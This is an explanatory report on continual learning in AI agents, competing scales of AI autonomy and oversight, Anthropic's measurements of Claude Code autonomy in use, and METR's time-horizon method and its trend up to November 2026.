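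Patel himself set out this reply in June 2026 and gave two main reasons for rejecting it. First, people compress their experience into intuitions that also apply to new cases, and an ever-growing record is a poor substitute for this. Second, what a model learns in one user's context doesn't benefit anyone else, so companies throw away their best information about how their models fail in real work. He also acknowledged a problem with updating the weights. Models learn from a few examples in context, but training needs far more than one user can supply. He therefore regards learning from little data and continual learning as closely connected problems.

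Patel's forecasts have changed much more than his diagnosis. In December 2025 he wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. In November 2026, Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. The speed of progress in mathematics persuaded him. Computers can check many results in AI research, as they can in mathematics, so he expects AI to automate AI research soon and then make rapid progress on everything else. Kokotajlo had described a similar route the year before. Yet later that month, Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still said that GPT-6 "can't be my video editor", even though it can solve Millennium Prize problems.

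### Tests over a sequence of tasks

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents improve with experience by hiding something learnable in a series of related problems. In one of its six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and earns a higher score for using fewer. If it remembers the database's quirks, it can answer later questions with fewer queries. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent remembers becomes wrong.

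They ran each system both with its accumulated experience and with a fresh start on every problem. The normalized gain is

(score with memory − score without memory) / (maximum score − score without memory)

If an agent scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15 / 0.60, or 25%. The table shows average gains and the cost of a run for two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Mem0 and ACE are systems that extract and organize memories automatically.

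| What carries experience forward | GPT-5.4 | Cost | Sonnet 4.6 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context window | 20.1% | $18.40 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Notepad the model edits | 7.8% | $14.30 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Mem0 | 20.2% | $18.30 | – | – |
| ACE | 8.6% | $62.80 | – | – |
| Company's coding agent, with compaction | 14.6% | $27.20 | 23.9% | $38.60 |

Keeping the full history beat the notepad and ACE, but Mem0 matched it in gain, so the results only partly support Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that keeping the history beats dedicated memory systems. The margin of error for GPT-5.4 with full history was also 9 points either way. Keeping the full history works best when it all fits in the model's context, and these sequences had at most tens of problems. The maximum score may be out of reach for any learner, so a gain of 25% doesn't mean that the agent learned a quarter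 as well as a person would.

The agents learned more on some tasks than on others. The best system improved clearly at sales forecasting and mapping radio transmitters, but hardly at all at poker or predicting disease outbreaks. Agents commonly failed by forming a wrong belief early and sticking to it despite feedback that their answers were wrong.

*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrower test, in which an agent did 12 rounds of code repair and the same families of task kept returning. The agent saved instructions that had passed a test. When it stored them by task family, its average performance was 0.055 higher than that of an agent that never updated its memory, and 0.063 higher than with one memory for all tasks. The shared memory was therefore slightly worse than never updating, because instructions that helped with one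 family interfered with others. This resembles catastrophic forgetting, but it occurred in written instructions, and storing them by task family was enough to fix it.

The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) resembles ordinary employment more closely. Professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each of which consists of five connected assignments. In one task, an engineer compares two versions of a chip design, diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes, checks the chip's security and writes a notice for customers. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next, and may keep notes throughout the exam. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 42% of assignments with one submission each. With feedback and a second try it passed 48%, and it completed all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks.

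These scores alone are a poor measure of continual learning. The exam's designers say that measuring how much an agent's retained knowledge helps would still require a comparison with an agent whose memory they reset before each task. Even an agent with no memory problems would often fail to complete all five assignments. Opus 5 passed 79% of first assignments on a single submission, and at that rate it would pass five independent assignments only 31% of the time. With one submission per assignment, it completed all five in 20% of tasks. Later assignments have longer checklists, so the difference between 31% and 20% may be due to difficulty rather than forgetting.

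The harness did affect scores on the exam. Six models each did better in the Hermes-Agent harness than in OpenClaw, averaging 28% against 17% when they had a second try. The models tested on all three benchmarks were older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose rapidly during 2026, so the newest models might do better on these benchmarks too.

### Updating weights during use

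None of these tests included an agent that changes its weights as it works, though researchers are developing several ways to do this. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey from July, found 87 papers on updating weights during deployment, including some in which a model has a periodic "sleep" phase to move what it learned in context into its weights.

*Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes a method that adds a small table of adjustable numbers, W, to some of a model's layers. As the model reads, the software represents the current passage as a list of numbers k and information about the next token as a list v. It then updates the table:

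W ← W + η v kᵀ

Here η sets the size of the step, and v kᵀ is a grid of every number in v multiplied by every number in k. When the model later reads a passage similar to k, W pushes its output towards v. The text being read provides the right answers, so nobody has to grade anything. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses part of a model's existing weights for this, so developers can add the ability without retraining the model from scratch.

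However, such updates are usually temporary. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) distinguishes these "fast weights", which are specific to one stretch of text, from the pretrained weights, which stay fixed during use. Fast weights may be a more compact substitute for a long context, but if the software discards them when a session ends, the agent has to start again in the next one.

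Lasting updates already work where many users supply the same kind of feedback. Patel's example is the model behind Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers. It handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions programmers accept. This method doesn't help the model learn how a particular company works, because no single company produces nearly that much data.

Self-distillation might need less. After a long session, the model with the whole session in its context acts as the teacher, and the same model without that context is the student. The student learns to match the teacher's predictions, so some of what the teacher learned from the session ends up in the student's weights. The student can't learn anything this way that the teacher didn't pick up. Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 an AI could work alongside someone for a week and then, if the person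 approves of the work, retain what it learned.

### An agent with perfect notes and fixed weights

Suppose an agent edits Patel's videos for six months. Every evening it writes perfect notes on what it learned, and every morning it rereads them, but its weights never change. Has it learned the job?

Transformer's article describes learning as the updating of weights, so the agent's notes wouldn't count. It compares today's models to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. The *Continual Learning Exam* would count the notes, because its definition includes any lasting change to the agent that improves later work. The second definition is better for judging adaptability. If the agent edits new videos better with its notes than without them, the model and notes together have learned, even though the model itself hasn't. Anyone could undo this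 learning by deleting the notes, or pass it on to another copy of the model by sharing them.

It is harder to say whether notes on video editing could ever be perfect. A sense of when to cut away from a speaker is more difficult to write down than a fact such as "prices are in cents for electronics", though the notes could include fifty cuts that Patel rejected alongside the versions he preferred. The saxophone analogy also makes notes look worse than they are, because each student who reads the teacher's notes is a beginner, while the model already has many skills and may only need to know which ones to use. If the model lacks the underlying skill, the analogy holds and rereading the notes won't help. An agent with fixed weights can do only what its model can do when given the best possible text.

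Dan Biderman, founder of an AI memory company, points out in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that people return to work the next day with their notes and a new intuition about where to look. An agent with fixed weights has to get that intuition from its notes too, and as the file grows, it will have to choose which parts to read.

An experiment could show how much this matters for a given job. Researchers would give three copies of a model the same six months of work: one without memory, one with notes and one that updates its weights. They would then test all three on videos unlike any described in the notes, and on tasks from before the six months to check for forgetting. If the copy with notes did as well as the one with updated weights, Patel would have no reason to prefer either.

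## Three meanings of autonomy and how each is graded

Suppose an agent learned to edit Patel's videos as well as his best human editor, but Patel still made it show him every cut before it went on to the next. The agent would have autonomy in the sense of ability, because it could finish the work without help, but not in the sense of permission, because it could not act without approval. It would also lack autonomy in the sense of choosing its own goals, because Patel decided to make the video.

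A thermostat has permission to act alone but almost no ability. It switches the heating on and off for years without anyone's approval, but it can't do anything else, and the householder chose the temperature. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a similar case in software, an agent that processes large volumes of calculations in the background without supervision, with a calculator as its only tool.

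An agent's choice of goals can vary independently of its ability and permission to act on its own. A builder who spends a year putting up a house alone has both, but her client chose the house. A research program might pick its own questions and still need a person to approve each experiment and repair its code. Most capable agents choose goals in a weaker sense, as steps toward a goal their user set. For example, a coding agent told to fix a crash may decide to write a test that reproduces it first. Whether an AI should have goals that serve no assignment at all is a harder question.

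Researchers' definitions of an AI agent differ on this point. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven of them. In one from 1997, an autonomous agent pursues "its own agenda", while in one from 1999 it acts to meet its "design objectives". Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also mention the philosophical distinction between negative freedom, or freedom from outside constraints, and positive freedom, which they describe as the capacity to pursue goals without assistance. These correspond roughly to permission and ability.

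### The Levels of AGI scheme

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) proposes the Levels of AGI, a grid for classifying AI systems. The rows grade a system's performance against people who have the relevant skill. For example, its English writing is compared only with that of fluent, literate English speakers. An Emerging system matches or slightly beats an unskilled person. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system at least the 90th, and an Exceptional system at least the 99th. A Superhuman system outperforms everyone.

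The columns separate narrow systems from general ones. Deep Blue is an Exceptional Narrow AI, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is a Superhuman Narrow AI. A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. In 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as an Emerging AGI because it was Competent at short essays and simple coding but not at most other tasks.

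The scheme does not specify which tasks to test or how many a system must pass. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later paper that builds on the scheme, still finds it unclear how to tell how far AI systems are from human cognitive abilities.

Autonomy has its own scale, from 0, where a person does everything, to 5, where the AI is fully autonomous. Morris and colleagues kept this scale separate from the grid partly because they wanted AGI to depend on what a system can do, whereas how a system is used also depends on law, ethics and social acceptance. For example, if a hospital forbids an AI to prescribe drugs, the AI's medical ability stays the same.

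They also argue that greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but not necessarily desirable. Even when fully self-driving cars are widely available, learners will need cars they have to drive themselves, and some people will drive for fun. Risk also depends on both capability and autonomy, so knowing only how capable a system is isn't enough to judge how dangerous it will be in use.

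*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the scheme with stating exactly what role autonomy plays. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) takes the opposite approach and builds minimum autonomy scores into its levels. Its lowest level, for fixed automation, requires a score of at least 0.95 on scripted workflows, while the next level, for agents based on language models, requires only 0.5 on bounded tasks. An autonomy score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the work.

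### Grading by the user's role

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user, who may be a person or another AI. This definition is closest to autonomy as permission. They illustrate their five levels with an imaginary agent that has the same model, tools and request at every level. The request is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

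At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research while the agent suggests search queries or summarizes a report on request. At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work, though the user can take over the agent's share at any time. At level 3 the agent leads and the user is a consultant, who answers questions about what to explore but can change the work only by sending feedback. At level 4 the user is an approver, whom the agent needs only for steps such as supplying a password or confirming the format of the final report. At level 5 the user is an observer with access to activity logs and an emergency off-switch.

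*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses these levels to sort companies' own agents by risk, with stricter controls at higher levels. But Feng and colleagues warn that a difference in level can exaggerate a difference in risk. If a level 4 agent can start earning money as soon as its user clicks "approve", it is about as risky as a level 5 agent that doesn't need the click.

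A proposed "assisted evaluation" measures an agent's level of autonomy by the least user involvement it needs to pass a set of tasks. The tester first sets a pass mark and runs the agent without a user. If the agent passes, it is at level 5. If it fails, the tester repeats the tasks with a user who may give approvals, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent passes.

This procedure doesn't quite measure what the definition describes. An agent may fail the first round because it can't do the work or because its developer programmed it to wait for approval, and both failures count the same. An incompetent agent that never consults anyone would be at level 5 by design, yet fail every round. The test would be more informative if the tester also recorded why each run stopped.

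In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues inspect the code that controls an agent, without running it, and score how much impact the agent can have and how much oversight it gets. Feng and colleagues think this is useful as a first look but object that code doesn't show how the agent and its user interact.

### Autonomy as one of four dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade an agent on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy combines how much the agent can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter, so the same degree of control scores higher in the physical world than in a simulation. They give generality several grades because they think the two columns in the Levels of AGI grid are too coarse.

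AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, gets the same autonomy grade as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, A.3 on a scale from A.0 to A.5. AlphaGo plays without supervision, but people have to start its games and deal with technical problems. The two systems' other grades all differ. Claude gets 3 for generality and 4 for goal complexity, while AlphaGo gets 1 and 2. A Waymo self-driving car gets a higher autonomy grade than either, A.4, but a lower generality grade than Claude.

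Choosing goals is graded under goal complexity, not autonomy. The top grade requires an agent to generate its own goals without limit and to interpret vague objectives, which are quite different abilities. An agent that speeds up the checkout page when told to "make the website better" is interpreting a vague objective, while an agent that builds a website nobody asked for is generating its own goal.

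The table compares the three autonomy scales.

| Level | Morris and colleagues: the AI's role | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: what the AI does alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | – | Nothing |
| 1 | Tool for minor parts of a task | Operator | A single task |
| 2 | Consultant, when a person calls on it | Collaborator | A range of tasks, with a person ready to take over |
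| 3 | Collaborator, as an equal | Consultant | Most tasks, with a person's input on critical decisions |
| 4 | Expert that drives the work, with human guidance | Approver | All tasks in certain circumstances |
| 5 | Fully autonomous agent | Observer | All tasks, without oversight |

"Consultant" refers to the AI in one column and the user in another, so a "consultant-level" agent could be either one that helps only when asked or one that runs the project.

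The top levels also differ in whether the agent consults people. Morris and colleagues assume that a fully autonomous agent knows when to do so. At level 5 of Feng and colleagues' scale, users cannot give the agent any input, and at level 4 the agent contacts them only when it is stuck or needs approval. An agent that still asks for advice can therefore be at most level 3 on this scale.

### One coding agent on three scales

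Claude Code's default settings require the user to approve each action, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Users can also turn on automatic approval. Suppose someone asks Claude Code to add a payment page to a shop's website. By default it proposes each change and waits. With automatic approval it continues until it finishes, has a question or the user interrupts. In a third, imaginary version, the user can only read the logs and switch it off. The definitions suggest roughly these levels:

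| Version | Morris and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval for every action | 3 or 4 | 1 or 2 | A.2 |
| Automatic approval | 4 | 3 | A.3 |
| Logs and off-switch only | Unclear | 5 | Unclear |

Turning on automatic approval raises the agent one or two levels on Feng and colleagues' scale, because the user becomes a consultant. The agent doesn't reach level 4, because it still asks the user for advice. The change makes little difference on Morris and colleagues' scale, since the AI was already driving the work and the user guiding it. The performance rating in their grid doesn't change.

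Only Feng and colleagues' scale has a definite place for the third version, because it grades the design regardless of how well the agent does the job. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.5 combines ability with permission, since it requires an agent that can perform every task and that nobody oversees. Taking away the user's controls removes the oversight, but Claude Code still doesn't meet A.5 if it sometimes gets stuck on payment pages.

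If Anthropic installs a better model without changing the settings, the agent's grades for performance, goal complexity and generality may rise, but its level on Feng and colleagues' scale stays the same. A company that reports "level 4 autonomy" therefore needs to specify the scale and the settings.

### Autonomy in everyday use

Anthropic measured autonomy in practice by analysing millions of interactions in Claude Code and through its API, which other companies use to build on its models. For Claude Code, it recorded how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user.

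The median stretch lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January, which Anthropic suggests may be because new users joined and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

Working time alone is a poor measure of autonomy. Renaming a variable may take ten seconds because there is nothing more to do, and a faster model will finish the same job sooner. A model that worked for an hour without making progress would score very well.

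Approvals and interruptions show how users supervise the agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic thinks people move from checking every step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. That seems plausible, though experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which would need more correction.

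Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the API, 73% of tool calls (individual actions such as running code) appeared to have some human involvement. The true share is probably lower, because Claude classified the calls and tended to see human involvement where there was none.

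According to the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its own code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The figure comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). "Steer or contribute" could cover anything from a short hint to rewriting half the change, so the 88% doesn't show how much help the AI needed. It also can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 73%, since one code change may involve hundreds of tool calls.

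### Why an agent may do less alone than it could

Anthropic lists the most common reasons Claude Code stopped itself. In 35% of cases it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 13% it asked about a vague or incomplete request. A good human contractor would often do the same, because only the customer knows what she wants. Another 12% of stops were requests for passwords or other access, which Claude Code would need however well it could program, and 11% were requests for approval.

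Some of the caution is deliberate. Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous, and the default settings ask every new user to approve Claude's actions. Low measured autonomy in use may therefore reflect the company's choices and users' habits as much as the model's limits.

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. One piece of evidence is that the longest working times rose smoothly across model releases. Another is that from August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also cites its model's much longer time horizon, but acknowledges that this is not directly comparable with working time.

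This evidence is suggestive, but the models and the product both improved during the same months, so some of the extra autonomy may have come from the models' greater ability. To separate autonomy from ability, a tester could give the same model the same tasks with and without mandatory approval and compare the finished work. Worse work without approval would mean that people had been catching real mistakes, while equally good work would mean that the approvals weren't making up for a lack of ability on those tasks.

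High autonomy in use can be just as misleading. When Anthropic had Claude rate groups of tool calls for autonomy from 1 to 10, routine checks on whether a computer system was working scored 8.0 and sending meeting reminders scored 7.6. These jobs need little ability, so people can leave them alone, as they would a thermostat. Moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory scored only 2.9. People presumably supervise such work because a mistake could be dangerous, however good the agent is at it.

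### Whether human-level AI needs goals of its own

One argument that human-level AI must be able to choose its own goals is that some human work requires it. A scientist has to decide which question to spend the next five years on, and a company's founder has to decide what the company should make. A system that can only carry out assignments could not do some of the most valuable human work. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that more general agents can set and pursue their own objectives across domains, which makes choosing goals part of being general.

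On the other side, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) discusses "oracles", systems that could answer questions at a superintelligent level without pursuing goals of their own. If an oracle could cure a disease on request, it would be odd to call it less intelligent than a human because it never decided to work on the disease. People who are content to do what their employer asks don't have subhuman minds either. Morris and colleagues likewise conclude that AGI is not necessarily synonymous with autonomy.

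Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate the ability to judge goals from the tendency to act on one's own goals. The scientist's skill is recognizing a promising question, and an oracle could use the same skill when someone asks what to study next. Human-level AI needs that ability, because people have it and use it at work, but it doesn't need to start the project uninvited.

A defender of self-chosen goals could reply that people learn which goals are worthwhile by pursuing some that turn out badly, and that an oracle would never get this experience. But an agent could learn this from assignments or from records of other people's failures. The ARC-AGI-3 games can't show whether that would be enough, because their designers chose every goal. In a better test, a system would receive a company's records up to some past date and propose projects for the company to start. Experts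 could then compare its proposals with those of experienced managers who had the same records, without the system having to start any of the projects.

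## How long a task AI can finish alone

Anthropic's figures for how long Claude Code works don't show how hard the work was. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person would need to do it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

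A two-hour horizon means that METR expects the AI to complete about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, not that the AI can work alone for two hours. The AI may need only twenty minutes for such a task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they often write a program in one go and look fewer things up.

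The parts of a long task depend on one another. When someone debugs a complicated system, for example, each repair may expose another fault, and the person has to remember what has already failed to make sense of the next step. A large amount of work isn't necessarily a long task. METR would treat a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

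### How METR calculates a horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script (a file of commands) from four file names, take a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Getting a 30-fold speedup from a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

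These lengths come from timing people. For the longer tasks, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and paid them bonuses for finishing and for beating other people's times. The final data came from more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. Kwa and colleagues took the geometric mean of only the successful times. If one person finishes in one hour and another in four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours. For 21 tasks without a usable human time, they estimated one.

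Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times, though METR now uses six runs. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, such as the speed of a program, METR sets a pass mark that represents human performance.

The next step is to fit a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI also uses for its capability index. Epoch infers a benchmark's difficulty from AI scores, whereas METR uses the logarithm of human time. The predicted chance of success is

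p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where t is the task's length for people, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. Software finds the h and β that best fit the agent's successes and failures. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve reaches 80%.

To get a margin of error, METR repeats the calculation thousands of times on random samples of its tasks and runs. The 95% confidence interval contains the middle 95% of the results. The interval doesn't account for other sources of error, such as differences between the tasks and real work.

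### GPT-5 as an example

In August 2025, METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, figures that tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Two points are enough to recover the curve. The arithmetic is easier with odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, because the formula then becomes

odds = (h / t)^β

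An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. With h = 137 minutes and t = 25 minutes, we get 4 = 5.48^β, so β = ln 4 / ln 5.48, or about 0.815. Each doubling of a task's length therefore divides the odds by 2^0.815, or about 1.76.

An 8-hour task takes 480 minutes. The odds of success are (137/480)^0.815, or 0.36, which makes the predicted chance 0.36/1.36, or about 26%.

This is only an illustration based on two rounded points. METR's 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's horizon ran from 68 to 281 minutes. With a curve of the same steepness, the chance of finishing an 8-hour task would be 17% at the lower limit and 39% at the upper.

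The 26% is also an average over very different tasks. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. So an employer who gave GPT-5 the same 8-hour job four times might well get four failures rather than one success.

### Ord's constant failure rate

An AI agent that can do an 8-hour task may still fail at a 16-hour one, even if the longer task is like two 8-hour tasks in a row. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord suggests a simple explanation, which is that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing the 8-hour task would then have only a 25% chance of finishing the 16-hour one.

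Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so the 50% horizon T becomes the agent's half-life:

p = 2^(−t/T)

Setting p to 0.8 gives t/T = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. This is consistent with the fact that an agent with an 80% chance of completing one stretch of work has a 0.8³, or 51%, chance of completing three in a row. An agent that had to be 99% reliable could only take on tasks about a seventieth as long as its 50% horizon.

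Ord found that this one-parameter curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as the logistic curve. He took that as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of steps in which failing any one step means failing the task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes for GPT-5 (0.322 × 137), but METR's figure is 25 minutes. The model also predicts a 9% chance of success on an 8-hour task, instead of 26%. GPT-5 therefore did worse on short tasks than the model predicts, and probably better on long ones.

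The failure rate may fall as an agent gets further into a task. An agent that misreads the instructions will probably go wrong early, while one that is still on track after half an hour has presumably understood what to do. But the same pattern would appear if the rate were constant within each task and some tasks were harder per minute than others. The harder tasks would cause most of the failures on short tasks, while most of the successes on long tasks would come from the easier ones. Since GPT-5 always passed some two-hour tasks and always failed others, this variation in difficulty probably explains much of the difference.

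METR's method may also partly explain the 25 minutes. In January 2026, METR (2026) published a list of limitations by one of the original paper's main authors, who noted that the 80% horizon is not a fully independent estimate. The curve has only two adjustable numbers. An agent that improves on very long tasks gets a flatter curve, which can lower its 80% horizon even if it does as well as before on short tasks.

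Ord has since changed his mind about the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, who added a second parameter, k:

p = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6. They changed little as models improved over the years, so progress came from a lower failure rate throughout the task. The three curves give these results for GPT-5:

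| Curve | 80% horizon | Success on an 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 44 minutes | 9% |
| Falling failure rate, k = 0.6 | 21 minutes | 23% |
| METR's logistic curve | 25 minutes | 26% |

For people in METR's data, k is about 0.37, which could matter a great deal on long tasks. If a person and an AI both had GPT-5's 50% horizon, their k values would give the person a 14% chance of finishing a 40-hour task and the AI only 2%. However, Ord pointed out in 2025 that pooling people of different ability makes the success rate fall more slowly as tasks get longer, even if each person fails at a constant rate. The gap may therefore be weak evidence of how an individual worker copes with a long job.

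The time horizon at high reliability is even harder to estimate. According to Ord, Hamilton's curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's type of curve does, and the data aren't enough to determine which is right. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. According to the January note, measuring one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could complete only 98%.

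### The trend up to November 2026

Kwa and colleagues plotted each leading model's horizon against its release date. From 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). It rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025.

They also read samples of failed runs to see what had improved. One apparent improvement was in recovering from mistakes, which is part of what sustained autonomy requires. In 12 of 31 failures, a GPT-4 model from November 2023 kept repeating an action that didn't work. OpenAI's later o1 model did this in only 2 of 32, though it abandoned the task too early in 16. The two sets aren't directly comparable, because o1 solved more of the easier tasks and so failed on harder ones.

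In early 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but the estimate since 2023 fell from 165 days (129 to 211) to 131 days (107 to 161). Estimated horizons fell for older models and rose for newer ones, including a 55% increase for GPT-5. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so some of the apparent acceleration depends on which tasks it happened to include.

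The table gives the main results since August 2025.

| Model | Task set | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Original | 2 h 17 min | 1 h 8 min – 4 h 41 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min – 20 h 25 min |
| GPT-5 | 1.1 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min – 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.1 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min – 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.1 | About 12 h | 5 h 18 min – 66 h |
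| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a work week | – |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model could do most of the tasks. To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails. METR (2026) noted in March that none of its roughly 230 tasks took longer than 30 hours. METR's David Rein publicly stressed how noisy the estimate was, according to Understanding AI. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it also posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

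On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal gives no confidence interval for either figure. The models still fell short of people on tasks that depend on judgement.

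Horizons that double every seven months grow about 3.3-fold in a year, while those that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold. The change looks smaller next to Time Horizon 1.1, because 3.6 months is about 110 days, within the 107 to 161 days that METR had already estimated for models since 2023. Newsroom America says the original chart shows a four-month doubling, but that matches this later estimate, not the seven months in the 2025 paper.

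The work week also roughly fits the faster trend. If a 12-hour horizon in February doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 46 hours in September, when GPT-6 Astra appeared. The check is loose because both the tasks and the estimates changed in between.

Forecasters had expected slower progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting in January that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, with 40 hours as her 80th percentile. By March, Cotra, who now works at METR, called her software forecasts "much too conservative". Kwa and colleagues had projected from their trend that the horizon would reach one month, or 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2030. If the horizon stood at 40 hours in late November 2026 and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach one month around the start of July 2027.

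It isn't clear what such a horizon would mean. The January note points out that most human tasks lasting months require collaboration, whereas METR's were all self-contained. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to complete a three-year project alone, or it might need the usual feedback from a manager. None of METR's tasks at the time involved interacting with a person, so its results couldn't distinguish between the two.

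### How reliable the human times are

METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1 and estimated the rest. According to Faisal, the human times in the November task set are also mostly estimates. A wrong estimate can directly change a model's horizon. If METR estimates that a task takes people 20 hours but they would need only 10, an agent that completes it gets too much credit.

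METR replies that random errors in the human times make little difference to the trend. The tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so even errors that grow with task length wouldn't change the long-run doubling time much. But the January note also includes a warning from METR's Tom Cunningham that if METR systematically misjudged the long tasks, it could also have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025. The same presumably applies to 2026, when the leading models' scores depended even more on long tasks.

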